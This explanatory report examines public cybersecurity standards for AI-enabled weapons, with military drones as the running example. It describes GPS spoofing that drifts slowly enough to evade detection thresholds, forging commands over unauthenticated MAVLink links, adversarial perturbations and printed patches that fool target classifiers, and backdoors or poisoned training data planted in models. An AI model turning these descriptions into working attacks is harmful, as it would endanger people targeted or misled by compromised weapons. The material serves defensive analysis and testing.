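# Cybersecurity standards for AI-enabled weapons and the absence of a public minimum

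## What counts as a public minimum standard for an AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system that uses a machine-learned component to help navigate, or to help find, identify, select or engage targets. This component, called a model, learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A weapon counts as AI-enabled whether a person approves every strike or none. Cybersecurity standards for these weapons are rules about how well they must withstand attempts to deceive them, cut their communications, seize control of them or sabotage them.

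These weapons are already in daily use. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most still depend on a human pilot controlling them by radio, but Bondar and Mande write that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there.

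### Autonomous weapon systems

Much of the public debate concerns a different category, the autonomous weapon system. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, essentially defines this as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still do much by itself, including tracking targets, ranking them and homing in on them at the end.

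The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, points out that these definitions depend on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. So the two categories overlap but are not the same. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives two examples. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could already find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous long before modern machine learning. The Altius, a far more sophisticated drone from the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to strike, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. A change of procedure, and perhaps of software, would make the same aircraft autonomous.

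No definition of an autonomous weapon system has won international agreement. The research organisation RAND, in evidence included in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, noted that the American, Chinese and British definitions are similar but that each differs to a legally significant degree. Observers also disagree about whether such weapons exist yet. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security, while Bondar and Mande hold that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. They would also widen the definition to include targeting software that directs other weapons, treating it as an autonomous weapon system in its own right.

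For security, "AI-enabled" is a more useful category than "autonomous" because weapons that keep a human in control can also be compromised. An attacker who takes over the radio link of a semi-autonomous drone has captured an armed drone. An operator who approves strikes based on a model's reports can be misled if an enemy has found a way to make the model wrong.

### An example drone

A hypothetical drone weighs about three kilograms and carries an explosive charge, a satellite navigation receiver and a camera. It also has a classifier, a model that sorts objects in the camera's video into types such as "armoured vehicle" or "bus". An operator watches the video over a radio link at a ground station, which is a laptop with an antenna, and approves each strike. The manufacturer sends the drone software updates remotely.

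The satellite receiver calculates the drone's position from faint signals. An enemy with a nearby transmitter can jam the receiver by drowning out those signals with noise, or spoof it by imitating them. If the receiver accepts the imitation as real, the drone computes a false position and flies accordingly.

Decoys can also spoof the camera. The classifier has a subtler weakness, the adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer. A pattern of paint on a vehicle might be enough. An attacker can also interfere while developers are training the classifier, by corrupting the training data (data poisoning) or by hiding a behaviour in the model that a chosen trigger activates (a backdoor).

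Jamming also works on the radio link. It cuts off the operator, and the drone might then land, fly home or carry on to the target, depending on its design. In a takeover, which is worse, an unauthorised party can command the weapon, perhaps because the drone cannot verify that commands come from its operator.

The ground station is a computer and has a computer's usual weaknesses. Hacking, meaning unauthorised entry through a software flaw or a stolen password, can give an intruder every power the operator has. Even without sending a command, the intruder could alter the picture on the screen and lead the operator to approve a strike on the wrong target. If one station runs twenty drones, a single break-in gives the intruder access to all of them.

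Remote updates let the manufacturer fix flaws quickly, but whoever controls the update channel can change the software on every weapon in the fleet. An insider, a supplier or an intruder can plant a deliberate malfunction through that channel, or through a component from a compromised supplier, and trigger it later. A drone with such a fault may well pass every flight test on the day of delivery.

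Defence officials know about these dangers. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of a weapon "failure" includes enemy cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as more ordinary causes such as coding errors and human mistakes. The list doesn't name poisoned training data, but it is open-ended. The requirements officials place on the drone's builders are a separate matter and depend on the kind of rule officials use.

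### Kinds of rule

The table shows one concern in six forms, using invented wording. The concern is that a stranger might command the drone over its radio link.

| Kind of rule | How it might read | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The drone must be resilient to interference. | Whoever adopted it, with wide room for judgement |
| Guidance | Designers should consider checking the origin of each command. | Usually nobody |
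| Control baseline | Systems whose compromise could kill people must check the origin of each command, unless the programme records a reason to do otherwise. | The programme, until someone tailors the measure out |
| Contract term | The supplier will deliver drones that reject commands without valid proof of origin, or forfeit payment. | The parties to that contract |
| Technical standard | Proof of origin takes this form; testers check it by this procedure. | Nobody, until a contract or a law adopts it |
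| Law | No armed drone may enter service until it has passed that procedure. | Everyone within the law's scope |

A principle sets an aim without specifying how to meet it. Under the heading "Reliable and Secure", the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) gives a typical one, saying that AI technologies must perform reliably "with resilience to change or interference", including provisions for the risk of failure. The policy applies across the department and the armed forces, but this principle includes no measure of resilience and no test for it, so the example drone's designers could not tell from it whether their radio link was good enough. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a similar gap in targeting, where the policy gives commanders principles but does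 not yet define the operational standard they must meet.

A control baseline is less of a minimum than it appears. It starts as a standard list of security measures, which is longer for systems whose compromise would do more harm. The programme team then tailors the list by adding, dropping or changing measures, and records its reasons. Finally, a named official accepts the remaining risk and allows the system into use, a decision known as authorisation. Two very similar drones can therefore have different protections and both be fully compliant.

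A technical standard, by contrast, is something engineers can build to and testers can check against, but it is not binding on its own. It becomes binding when lawmakers write it into law, as the European Union has done for small civil drones. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, as published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), requires most classes of drone to have a serial number that complies with ANSI/CTA-2063-A, an American industry standard.

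Directive 3000.09 binds the whole US Department of Defense, but it is the department's own policy rather than a law, so the department's leaders can rewrite it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, but no replacement text was publicly known by early December 2026, so the definitions above are those of 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on June 10 that would write the directive's review process into law, as Xiaodon Liang reports in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If that draft became law, a future secretary could not drop the process by signing a new directive, because Congress would first have to repeal the law.

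### Four tests

A security requirement counts as a public minimum standard for AI-enabled weapons if it is published, binding and testable, and every such weapon must meet it before use.

1. Is it published? An outsider must be able to read the requirement itself, with any threshold in it. A public title over a secret annex does not pass.
2. Is it binding? The weapon must stay out of use if it falls short. A rule that the programme may waive or tailor away for a particular drone is something less than a minimum.
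3. Can an examiner test for it? Two competent people with the same drone in front of them should reach the same verdict. The U.S. Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means bringing the risk of unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. That is a reasonable aim, since a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe and useless, but without a figure for "acceptable" the two examiners could honestly disagree.
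4. Does it address AI weapons in particular? A rule for military computers in general might protect the example drone's ground station and say nothing useful about its classifier. A rule for AI in general can miss in the other direction. The Australian Department of Defence uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An office program that sorts email would qualify.

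Civilian rules for smart devices illustrate what meeting a public minimum standard can involve. Under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025*, the password on a household device must be unique to that device or chosen by its user, and a manufacturer may not create unique passwords by numbering them "password1", "password2" and so on. The manufacturer must also publish a contact point for reports of security flaws and an end date for security updates, which it may not later replace with an earlier one. The rules took effect on 4 March 2026, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Security Standards for Smart Devices*. *Australia*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, traces them to a European technical standard.

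Those rules pass the first three tests easily. Anyone can read them, a supplier may not knowingly sell a device that breaks them, and a tester with two devices from the same production line can find out in minutes whether they share a password. They fail the fourth because they cover consumer goods. The four tests also leave open who checks compliance. Under these rules, the manufacturer prepares its own statement of compliance, which declares its own opinion that the product meets the standard.

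The EU's drone rules come closer to the example. A civil drone in class C2, which covers drones under four kilograms, must have a control link "protected against unauthorised access to the command and control functions" unless it flies on a tether. If the drone loses the link, it must either recover it reliably and predictably or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. These public rules therefore already address takeover and loss of link for civil drones of the example's weight. But the C2 list fails the fourth test because it doesn't cover weapons or machine-learned targeting. It may also fail the third, because it doesn't specify how skilled an intruder the link must keep out. The same annex is much more exact about physical harm. A drone in the lighter class C1 must weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a human head in a collision at terminal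 velocity.

### The question in dispute

Public rules for AI-enabled weapons exist, so critics of the present arrangements are wrong to say there is no public minimum if they mean there are no public rules at all. Their claim is harder to dismiss if they mean that no public rule passes all four tests. Later sections check this by applying the tests to documents from Australia, the United States, Britain and international forums.

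People who work on these weapons disagree about whether governments should publish such a minimum. Some hold that general military security rules are enough if specialists tailor them to each weapon. Others, most notably Australia's Department of Defence, rely on broad principles, internal controls and the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Advocates of a public minimum want a binding standard that every AI-enabled weapon must meet before anyone uses it. Opponents reply that publishing one would help attackers, delay weapons that soldiers need now, and raise the cost of drones that are meant to be cheap.

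People in the debate over a public minimum standard disagree most about two questions of fact: whether anyone can measure an AI weapon's resistance to attack well enough to set a pass mark, and whether militaries and their suppliers meet security requirements when nobody outside can check.

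## False navigation signals, captured radio links and hacked software

Whether anyone can set a pass mark for an AI-enabled weapon depends a good deal on the type of attack. A drone either obeys a forged radio command or ignores it, so two examiners will nearly always agree on whether it passed. False satellite signals are harder to judge, because a drone that resists a crude imitation may still follow one that misleads it gradually. Engineers can now prove some properties of software, but only those that someone has specified precisely.

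### False satellite signals

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to that satellite. Three such distances would fix the receiver's position if its clock were perfect. Because the clock is cheap and slightly wrong, the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out the clock error too. Light travels 100 metres in about 334 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so a timing error of that size in one signal puts the distance to that satellite wrong by 100 metres.

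Spoofing exploits a navigation receiver's sensitivity to signal timing. The format of civilian signals is public, so an attacker can transmit imitations with slightly altered timing. Delaying them all equally would only shift the receiver's clock, but unequal delays make the receiver compute a wrong position that is still consistent with the signals it receives. The real signals are weak after travelling some 20,000 kilometres, so a nearby transmitter easily overpowers them.

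In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe the best-known public demonstration. Their University of Texas laboratory carried it out at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified drone of about 4.5 kilograms, similar to those police forces used. It was hovering about 18 metres up when the team began transmitting false navigation signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals at first matched the real ones, then indicated that the drone was climbing. The autopilot corrected for a climb that wasn't happening, and the drone dropped sharply. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

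The Hornet Mini had an altimeter and did not use the height its satellite receiver reported. But its navigation software used the receiver's vertical speed, and a false speed reading was enough to bring the drone down. A second sensor protects a drone only if the software checks one sensor against the other, instead of just blending their readings.

The team gained control only briefly. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone this way is not difficult, but steering it precisely is hard because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment. In 2012 they estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a spoofer from scratch with a year's work. They also judged that a cheap commercial signal simulator could disrupt a drone's navigation, though it would not capture the drone as smoothly.

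Armed forces authenticate satellite navigation with encrypted military GPS signals. These follow a pattern that only someone with a secret key can generate, so a forger without the key cannot send a convincing imitation. However, each receiver must hold a secret, which is a drawback for cheap drones that often crash in enemy territory.

Encrypted military GPS signals are the main reason to doubt Iran's account of how it captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, so that it headed home on autopilot, and had then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because a CIA drone should have been using the encrypted signals. Some experts have suggested that the drone may have been programmed to fall back on civilian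 GPS when it lost the military signals, in which case jamming those signals would have opened it to spoofing. No public evidence has settled the matter, but the suggestion is a reason to require that testers attack a drone's fallback mode as well as its normal one.

Civilian users gained a form of authentication on 24 July 2025, when Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, began operational service of OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). Galileo transmits its navigation data with a short code computed from the data and a secret key, and releases the key only afterwards. The receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key, and then checks that the code matches the data. A forger learns the key too late to use it. Receivers therefore need no secrets of their own, which makes the service easier to adopt, as EUSPA, the EU agency that runs it, points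 out in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*.

OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal, but a receiver calculates its position from the signal's timing. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals late can therefore mislead the receiver with authentic data. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a further service that should narrow this gap by authenticating the timing signal itself. Users will download sections of an encrypted signal pattern in advance, locked with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released. Once a key arrives, the receiver can check whether the pattern was in the signal it recorded.

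According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. It lets a receiver identify data that fails its authentication check, but the drone's designers must still decide what the drone should do next. Regulators have still found it reliable enough to require, and since December 2025 every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have an OSNMA-capable tachograph, the device that records driving times.

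For a country without its own navigation satellites, these choices are largely made abroad. RMIT University's *2025 Australia Space Cyber Security Report* (2025), which the Australian Department of Defence funded, says that planned precision missiles and autonomous vehicles will make the Australian Defence Force more dependent on satellites. Its researchers found that funding estimates and acquisition guidelines do not link this dependence to the growing vulnerability. They call for comprehensive Australian security standards for space systems.

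**Directional antennas.** Genuine satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while an attacker's signals usually come from one place near the ground. A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) has several elements and combines their outputs so that signals from the attacker's direction cancel out. As a rule of thumb, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel *n* − 1 sources, so four elements can cancel three jammers.

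Russia has steadily added elements to the Kometa antennas on its guided bombs, which are ordinary bombs with a guidance kit. *Researchers* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, reports that the antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to twelve by April 2025, and that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, a version with sixteen is in mass production. It also summarises an attempt by journalists at Texty.org.ua to measure the effect from satellite images by counting craters outside open fields, presumably because fields contain few targets. Near Selidovo in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside open fields, against about 218 if the bombs had fallen at random, a ratio of 1.3. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

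The journalists think better antennas explain the change, but the evidence is indirect. They acknowledge that they didn't know the real aim points, and they compared two different stretches of front. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which they think may show Ukrainian jamming catching up. If so, an antenna that passed a jamming test in spring might have failed an updated one by summer.

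The cheapest defence against false satellite signals is to cross-check them against sensors that nearly every drone already has. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and the navigation software uses these measurements to predict the drone's position. The software raises an alarm if the gap between the predicted position and the satellite position, called the innovation, exceeds a threshold.

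But inertial sensors make errors too, and the errors grow quickly. Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The position error after *t* seconds is half the bias times *t* squared:

½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute

After five minutes the sensor's drift is 450 metres. With a threshold tighter than this, the drone would raise alarms about genuine signals, so a false drift slower than the sensor's own can pass unnoticed. Over the first minute, the false drift can average up to 0.3 metres per second, well below walking pace. In practice, the software keeps estimating the sensor's bias and correcting for it, which helps a lot. But it bases that estimate partly on satellite positions, which a slow enough spoofer can corrupt.

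Ordinary radio conditions require an even higher detection threshold. The innovation, which is the difference between measured and predicted values, also rises when signals are weak or bounce off buildings, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) notes. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes spoofing that exploits this by imitating GPS's natural drift.

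In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) simulated a neural network steering a drone past moving obstacles to test how much harm an attacker can do while staying below the threshold. An automated search looked for false signals that did the most damage with the least effect on the innovation. Under these attacks the drone's success rate fell from about 98 percent to 28–29 percent, and its median collision rate rose from 2 percent to 70–72 percent. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance, detection fell from nearly 1 for a conventional attack to between 0.50 and 0.56. Another detector, which monitored entire flights, had caught practically every conventional attack but raised the alarm in only 10 to 15 percent of these flights. The simulated attacker knew how the navigation software was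 structured, which is public information for open-source autopilots, but not exactly how the drone flew.

Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, detected spoofing faster than earlier checks by comparing inertial readings with the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which reveals movements of less than a centimetre. A car moves up and down by centimetres on an uneven road, and no spoofer can predict those jolts well enough to imitate them. In tests on recordings of drives through Austin, Texas, with artificial worst-case spoofing added, the method detected the attacks within two seconds. An earlier check that used only positions took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, enough time for a 75-metre error to build up, and another took three minutes. Gusts of wind jolt an aircraft in much the same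 way, but the study tested only a car and used a fixed reference station, which a drone over a battlefield may not have.

Shepard and colleagues proposed a pass-fail test as early as 2012. A laboratory would expose each navigation system to four standard attacks, and the system would pass if it detected each attack or was unaffected by it. They wanted the test to be compulsory for non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms). That weight limit would have exempted the Hornet Mini they had just captured, and it would also exempt the three-kilogram example drone.

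Their test is published and repeatable, but it uses a fixed set of attacks, and Panda's results show that a drone can detect conventional spoofing almost perfectly and still miss spoofing designed to evade its detector. A stronger requirement would use an automated search like Panda's to generate the attacks. The drone would have to raise an alarm before its position error exceeded a stated number of metres, then switch to a safe way of flying without satellites. The right limit depends on the weapon. An undetected error of 18 metres may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but in a strike it could mean hitting a neighbouring house.

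### Captured radio links

A drone's radio link carries commands in one direction and video in the other, and the two need different protection. In December 2009, US officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. The video was unencrypted, so anyone who could receive it could watch it. Officials saw no sign that the insurgents had taken control of a drone.

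Encryption would have kept the video private. Commands mainly need authentication, which lets the drone verify who sent them. The sender runs each command and a secret key through a formula that produces a short tag. The drone, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the command if the tags differ. An eavesdropper could still record a genuine "return home" command with its tag and transmit it again an hour later. Replay protection adds a counter or the time to each command so that the drone can reject any it has already received.

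Many drones fly without some or all of these protections. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) explains that the two leading open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, exchange messages with their operators through a protocol called MAVLink. Each message has a checksum, a number computed from its contents. The checksum catches accidental transmission errors, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone can compute one.

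*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) lists security gaps in MAVLink and the radios that carry it. MAVLink 1 has no encryption or authentication, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. MAVLink 2 adds optional authentication, but every device in the network has to share one key. Some of the radios that commonly carry MAVLink can encrypt the link, again with a single fixed key for the whole network. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) cites experiments in which Kwon and colleagues confirmed that a remote attacker could disable a drone's mission or force the drone to hover.

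Shared keys are especially risky for weapons because enemies collect wrecks. If twenty drones use the same key, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck can command the other nineteen. Giving each drone its own key prevents this. These findings concern open-source autopilots in their common configurations, and a weapons manufacturer may switch authentication on or use another protocol. Unlike buyers, the public usually can't check whether a manufacturer has done so.

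All this is fairly easy to turn into a testable requirement. The tester sends the drone commands without a tag, commands with a tag from the wrong key, recordings of genuine commands, and commands signed with another drone's key. The drone must ignore them all. A procedure like this would also give the EU's rule for class C2 civil drones the test it lacks.

Authentication can't keep a jammed link open, so designers must also decide what the drone does when the link fails. If it flies home by satellite navigation, the enemy could spoof the signal, as Iran claimed to have done with the RQ-170. If it lands, the enemy may pick up a working weapon. If it carries on to the target, the operator can't call off the strike when a bus full of people comes into view. No single choice suits every weapon, but a public rule could require the manufacturer to declare what the drone will do. Testers would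 then cut the link, both with satellite navigation working and with it jammed, and check that the drone behaves as declared.

### Jamming and the move to onboard AI

Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by replacing radio with a thin fibre-optic cable, which trails behind the drone and carries both commands and video. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable also prevents a takeover by radio, though an intruder in the ground station could still command the drone.

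Other drones do more of the guidance on board. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that Ukrainian operators still fly them by hand for most of the way, but that neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The attack can therefore still succeed if the link is lost in those final seconds. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can also navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals.

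It is unclear how autonomous Russia's drones have become. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The second claim goes further than Bondar and Mande's assessment of Russia's drones and a September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), which found that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Even if some designs can strike without an operator, that does not prove that any did so over Kyiv.

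False satellite signals won't divert a drone that navigates by camera alone, and forged commands can't affect one that no longer receives commands. But a drone with onboard guidance depends on its stored images and its model. Attackers therefore have more reason to target the model, and an operator may be unable to stop the drone if the model is wrong. A standard that covered only satellite navigation and radio links would miss a growing part of the problem.

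### Hacked software

Signed updates and secure boot are the basic defences against tampering with a drone's software. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who extracts the public key from a wreck can't use it to sign fake updates. The drone should also refuse older versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

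Secure boot repeats the check every time the drone starts. A small program permanently fixed in the chip verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If someone has altered any part, the drone stops or loads a safe copy. The classifier's data file also needs a signature, because an intruder who can replace that file can change what the drone recognises without changing any other software.

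These checks are easy to test. An examiner alters one byte of an update and tries to load it, then tries to load an old version. But a signature shows only that the software came from someone who holds the signing key. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws, and it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the key or an insider who is authorized to use it.

A drone's software always has some flaws, so engineers try to separate its parts so that a flaw in one doesn't endanger the rest. The example drone's video software handles complicated data from outside and is hard to secure. If no barrier separates it from the flight controls, an intruder who gets into the video software can fly the aircraft.

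DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, studied this problem during the 2010s in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) recounts that researchers first showed that an attacker could hijack an undefended drone through flaws in its network software. They then rebuilt the software on seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs apart, and showed that an attack on one program could no longer spread to another. In one trial, DARPA let professional hackers start from inside one part of the computer on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The hackers could disrupt that part but couldn't reach the flight controls from it.

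The programme also produced SMACCMPilot, an autopilot that accepts only authenticated and correctly formed commands. It has not been widely adopted, and an intruder who controls the ground station can still send harmful commands that meet both conditions. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) develops one remedy, which is to check the exchange of messages between the ground station and the drone against a formal set of rules. Engineers can examine those rules in advance to see whether they keep the drone safe. This remedy takes a lot of work because MAVLink has more than 200 kinds of message, and it is only as good as its rules.

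**Formal verification.** The seL4 microkernel was unusual because it had a mathematical proof that it works as specified. Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing looks for failures on only some inputs. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. For most of its history, formal verification was too expensive for ordinary software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

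AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. On 22 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the proofs guarantee that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude had to patch the code first in some cases, and it could not complete proofs for some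 targets.

Drones use open-source libraries too, for tasks such as decoding images, and intruders often get in through memory errors. The proofs are still far from enough to make a drone secure. They apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a manufacturer with different hardware would need new ones. They do not rule out other kinds of bug in the libraries. Even a proof that an image decoder never crashes would not show whether the classifier can distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle.

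Specialists disagree about how much weight to put on such proofs. Galois, a company that works on formal verification and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may come to depend on proving code safe instead of racing to patch the next flaw. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "verified" to mean very different things. A regulator could settle the meaning by publishing the exact property that each supplier must prove. Examiners who ran the same proof through the same checker would get the same verdict, and the supplier could keep its code secret from everyone except the examiners.

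**Patching.** Until proofs cover much more software, manufacturers will have to keep fixing flaws, and the work is getting more urgent. The number of known vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, largely because AI makes them easier to find, and attackers have the same tools. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that attackers may use AI to develop a working attack within hours. They may also combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

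That undermines the usual deadlines, which give organisations days or weeks to patch the most serious flaws and longer for the rest. The Directorate now recommends rapid patching or mitigation of flaws of every severity, automatically where the risk of a bad patch is low or the patch is easy to reverse. It asks executives to accept more frequent brief outages as a result. But it gives no deadline in hours, and the advice covers internet-facing services in government, critical infrastructure and large companies. For other devices, it suggests using a risk assessment to decide which would benefit from timely patching.

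This advice suits an internet-connected ground station quite well, but not the drone itself, which may spend months in a crate with no connection. A faulty patch could ground a whole fleet or, worse, change how the drones fly, so changes to flight software need testing, which can take longer than an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. A single deadline for the whole system would be too slow for the ground station or too fast for the drone. It would make more sense to require a temporary measure within hours, such as disconnecting the affected part, and a tested patch by a later date. Choosing suppliers who keep security patches separate from new features, as the Directorate advises, would help because smaller changes are quicker to test. Isolating the drone's systems from each other would also help, since a flaw in the video software is less urgent if an intruder can't get from there to the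 flight controls.

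## Attacks on the AI model and malfunctions planted by insiders or suppliers

Signed updates and secure boot ensure that a drone runs the classifier its manufacturer approved, but they can't verify that the scene in front of the camera is genuine. Anyone who can paint a roof or park a dummy vehicle can give the classifier misleading input. Even perfect encryption wouldn't correct a wrong classification before it reached the operator.

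### How small changes fool a classifier

A classifier turns an image into a score. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The classifier multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose it reports "armoured vehicle" whenever the score is above zero. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and the weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a lower score darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score slightly, and the total is

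10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

The score can fall by up to 5, though a little less in practice because a pixel that is already black can't get darker. An armoured vehicle that scored 3 would then score −2, and the classifier would label it as something else. A person comparing the two images would probably see no difference, since 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

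Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter, because its effects mostly cancel out. Each pixel contributes about 0.0005, and 10,000 random contributions typically add up to about 100 times that (the square root of 10,000), or 0.05. The deliberate change has a hundred times the effect. So a classifier that works well despite dust, rain and a noisy camera may still be easy to attack, and ordinary field trials won't reveal the problem.

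In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that modern classifiers, though not linear, can be fooled because they respond to small input changes in a roughly linear way. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore calculate which way to shift each pixel to cause an error. An enemy might extract that copy from a crashed drone. Without a copy, the attacker can train a similar model and design the attack on it, because adversarial examples often work on other models too, though less reliably.

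### Printed patches and decoys

An enemy on the ground can't edit the pixels in the drone's camera, but can place a printed pattern in its view. Woo and Lee (2026) studied such patterns in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They trained YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, to find cars from above. A detector is a model that locates and identifies objects in an image. A program repeatedly adjusted each pattern to lower the detector's confidence that any vehicle was present, while keeping to colours that a printer can reproduce.

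The tests compared a patterned sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with three long patterned strips on the ground around the car. The first tests used existing images with the patterns added by computer. The outdoor tests used printed patterns and three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and by a drone 60 metres above a car park. The table of outdoor results credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so those measurements may be several years old.

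| Pattern | Fall in confidence, edited images | Fall in confidence, side street |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips on the ground | 86% | 25–57% |

The two columns use slightly different formulas, so small differences between them mean little, but the ranking clearly reversed. The strips were the stronger attack in edited images and the weaker one outdoors, so a laboratory that tested only edited images would have prepared for the wrong attack. The strips probably did worse outdoors because they work by disturbing the car's surroundings, and a small error in placement or viewing angle spoils the effect. The roof sheet moves with the car, but its effect was less consistent in the car park, where confidence fell by 25 to 79 percent.

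Test results also depend on the measure used. Woo and Lee conclude that designing patterns with simulated fog, rain and snow doesn't make them more effective, because those patterns lowered the detector's confidence less. But by their own figures, the same patterns reduced detection accuracy more in all six comparisons. Anyone setting a pass mark would have to choose a measure, and for a weapon it should probably be how often the detector misses or misidentifies a vehicle.

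These results don't show how an up-to-date military system would fare. The attackers had full knowledge of one old detector. The outdoor figures give its average confidence, which might still have been high enough to detect the car. Some of the effect was ordinary camouflage. On edited images, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6.

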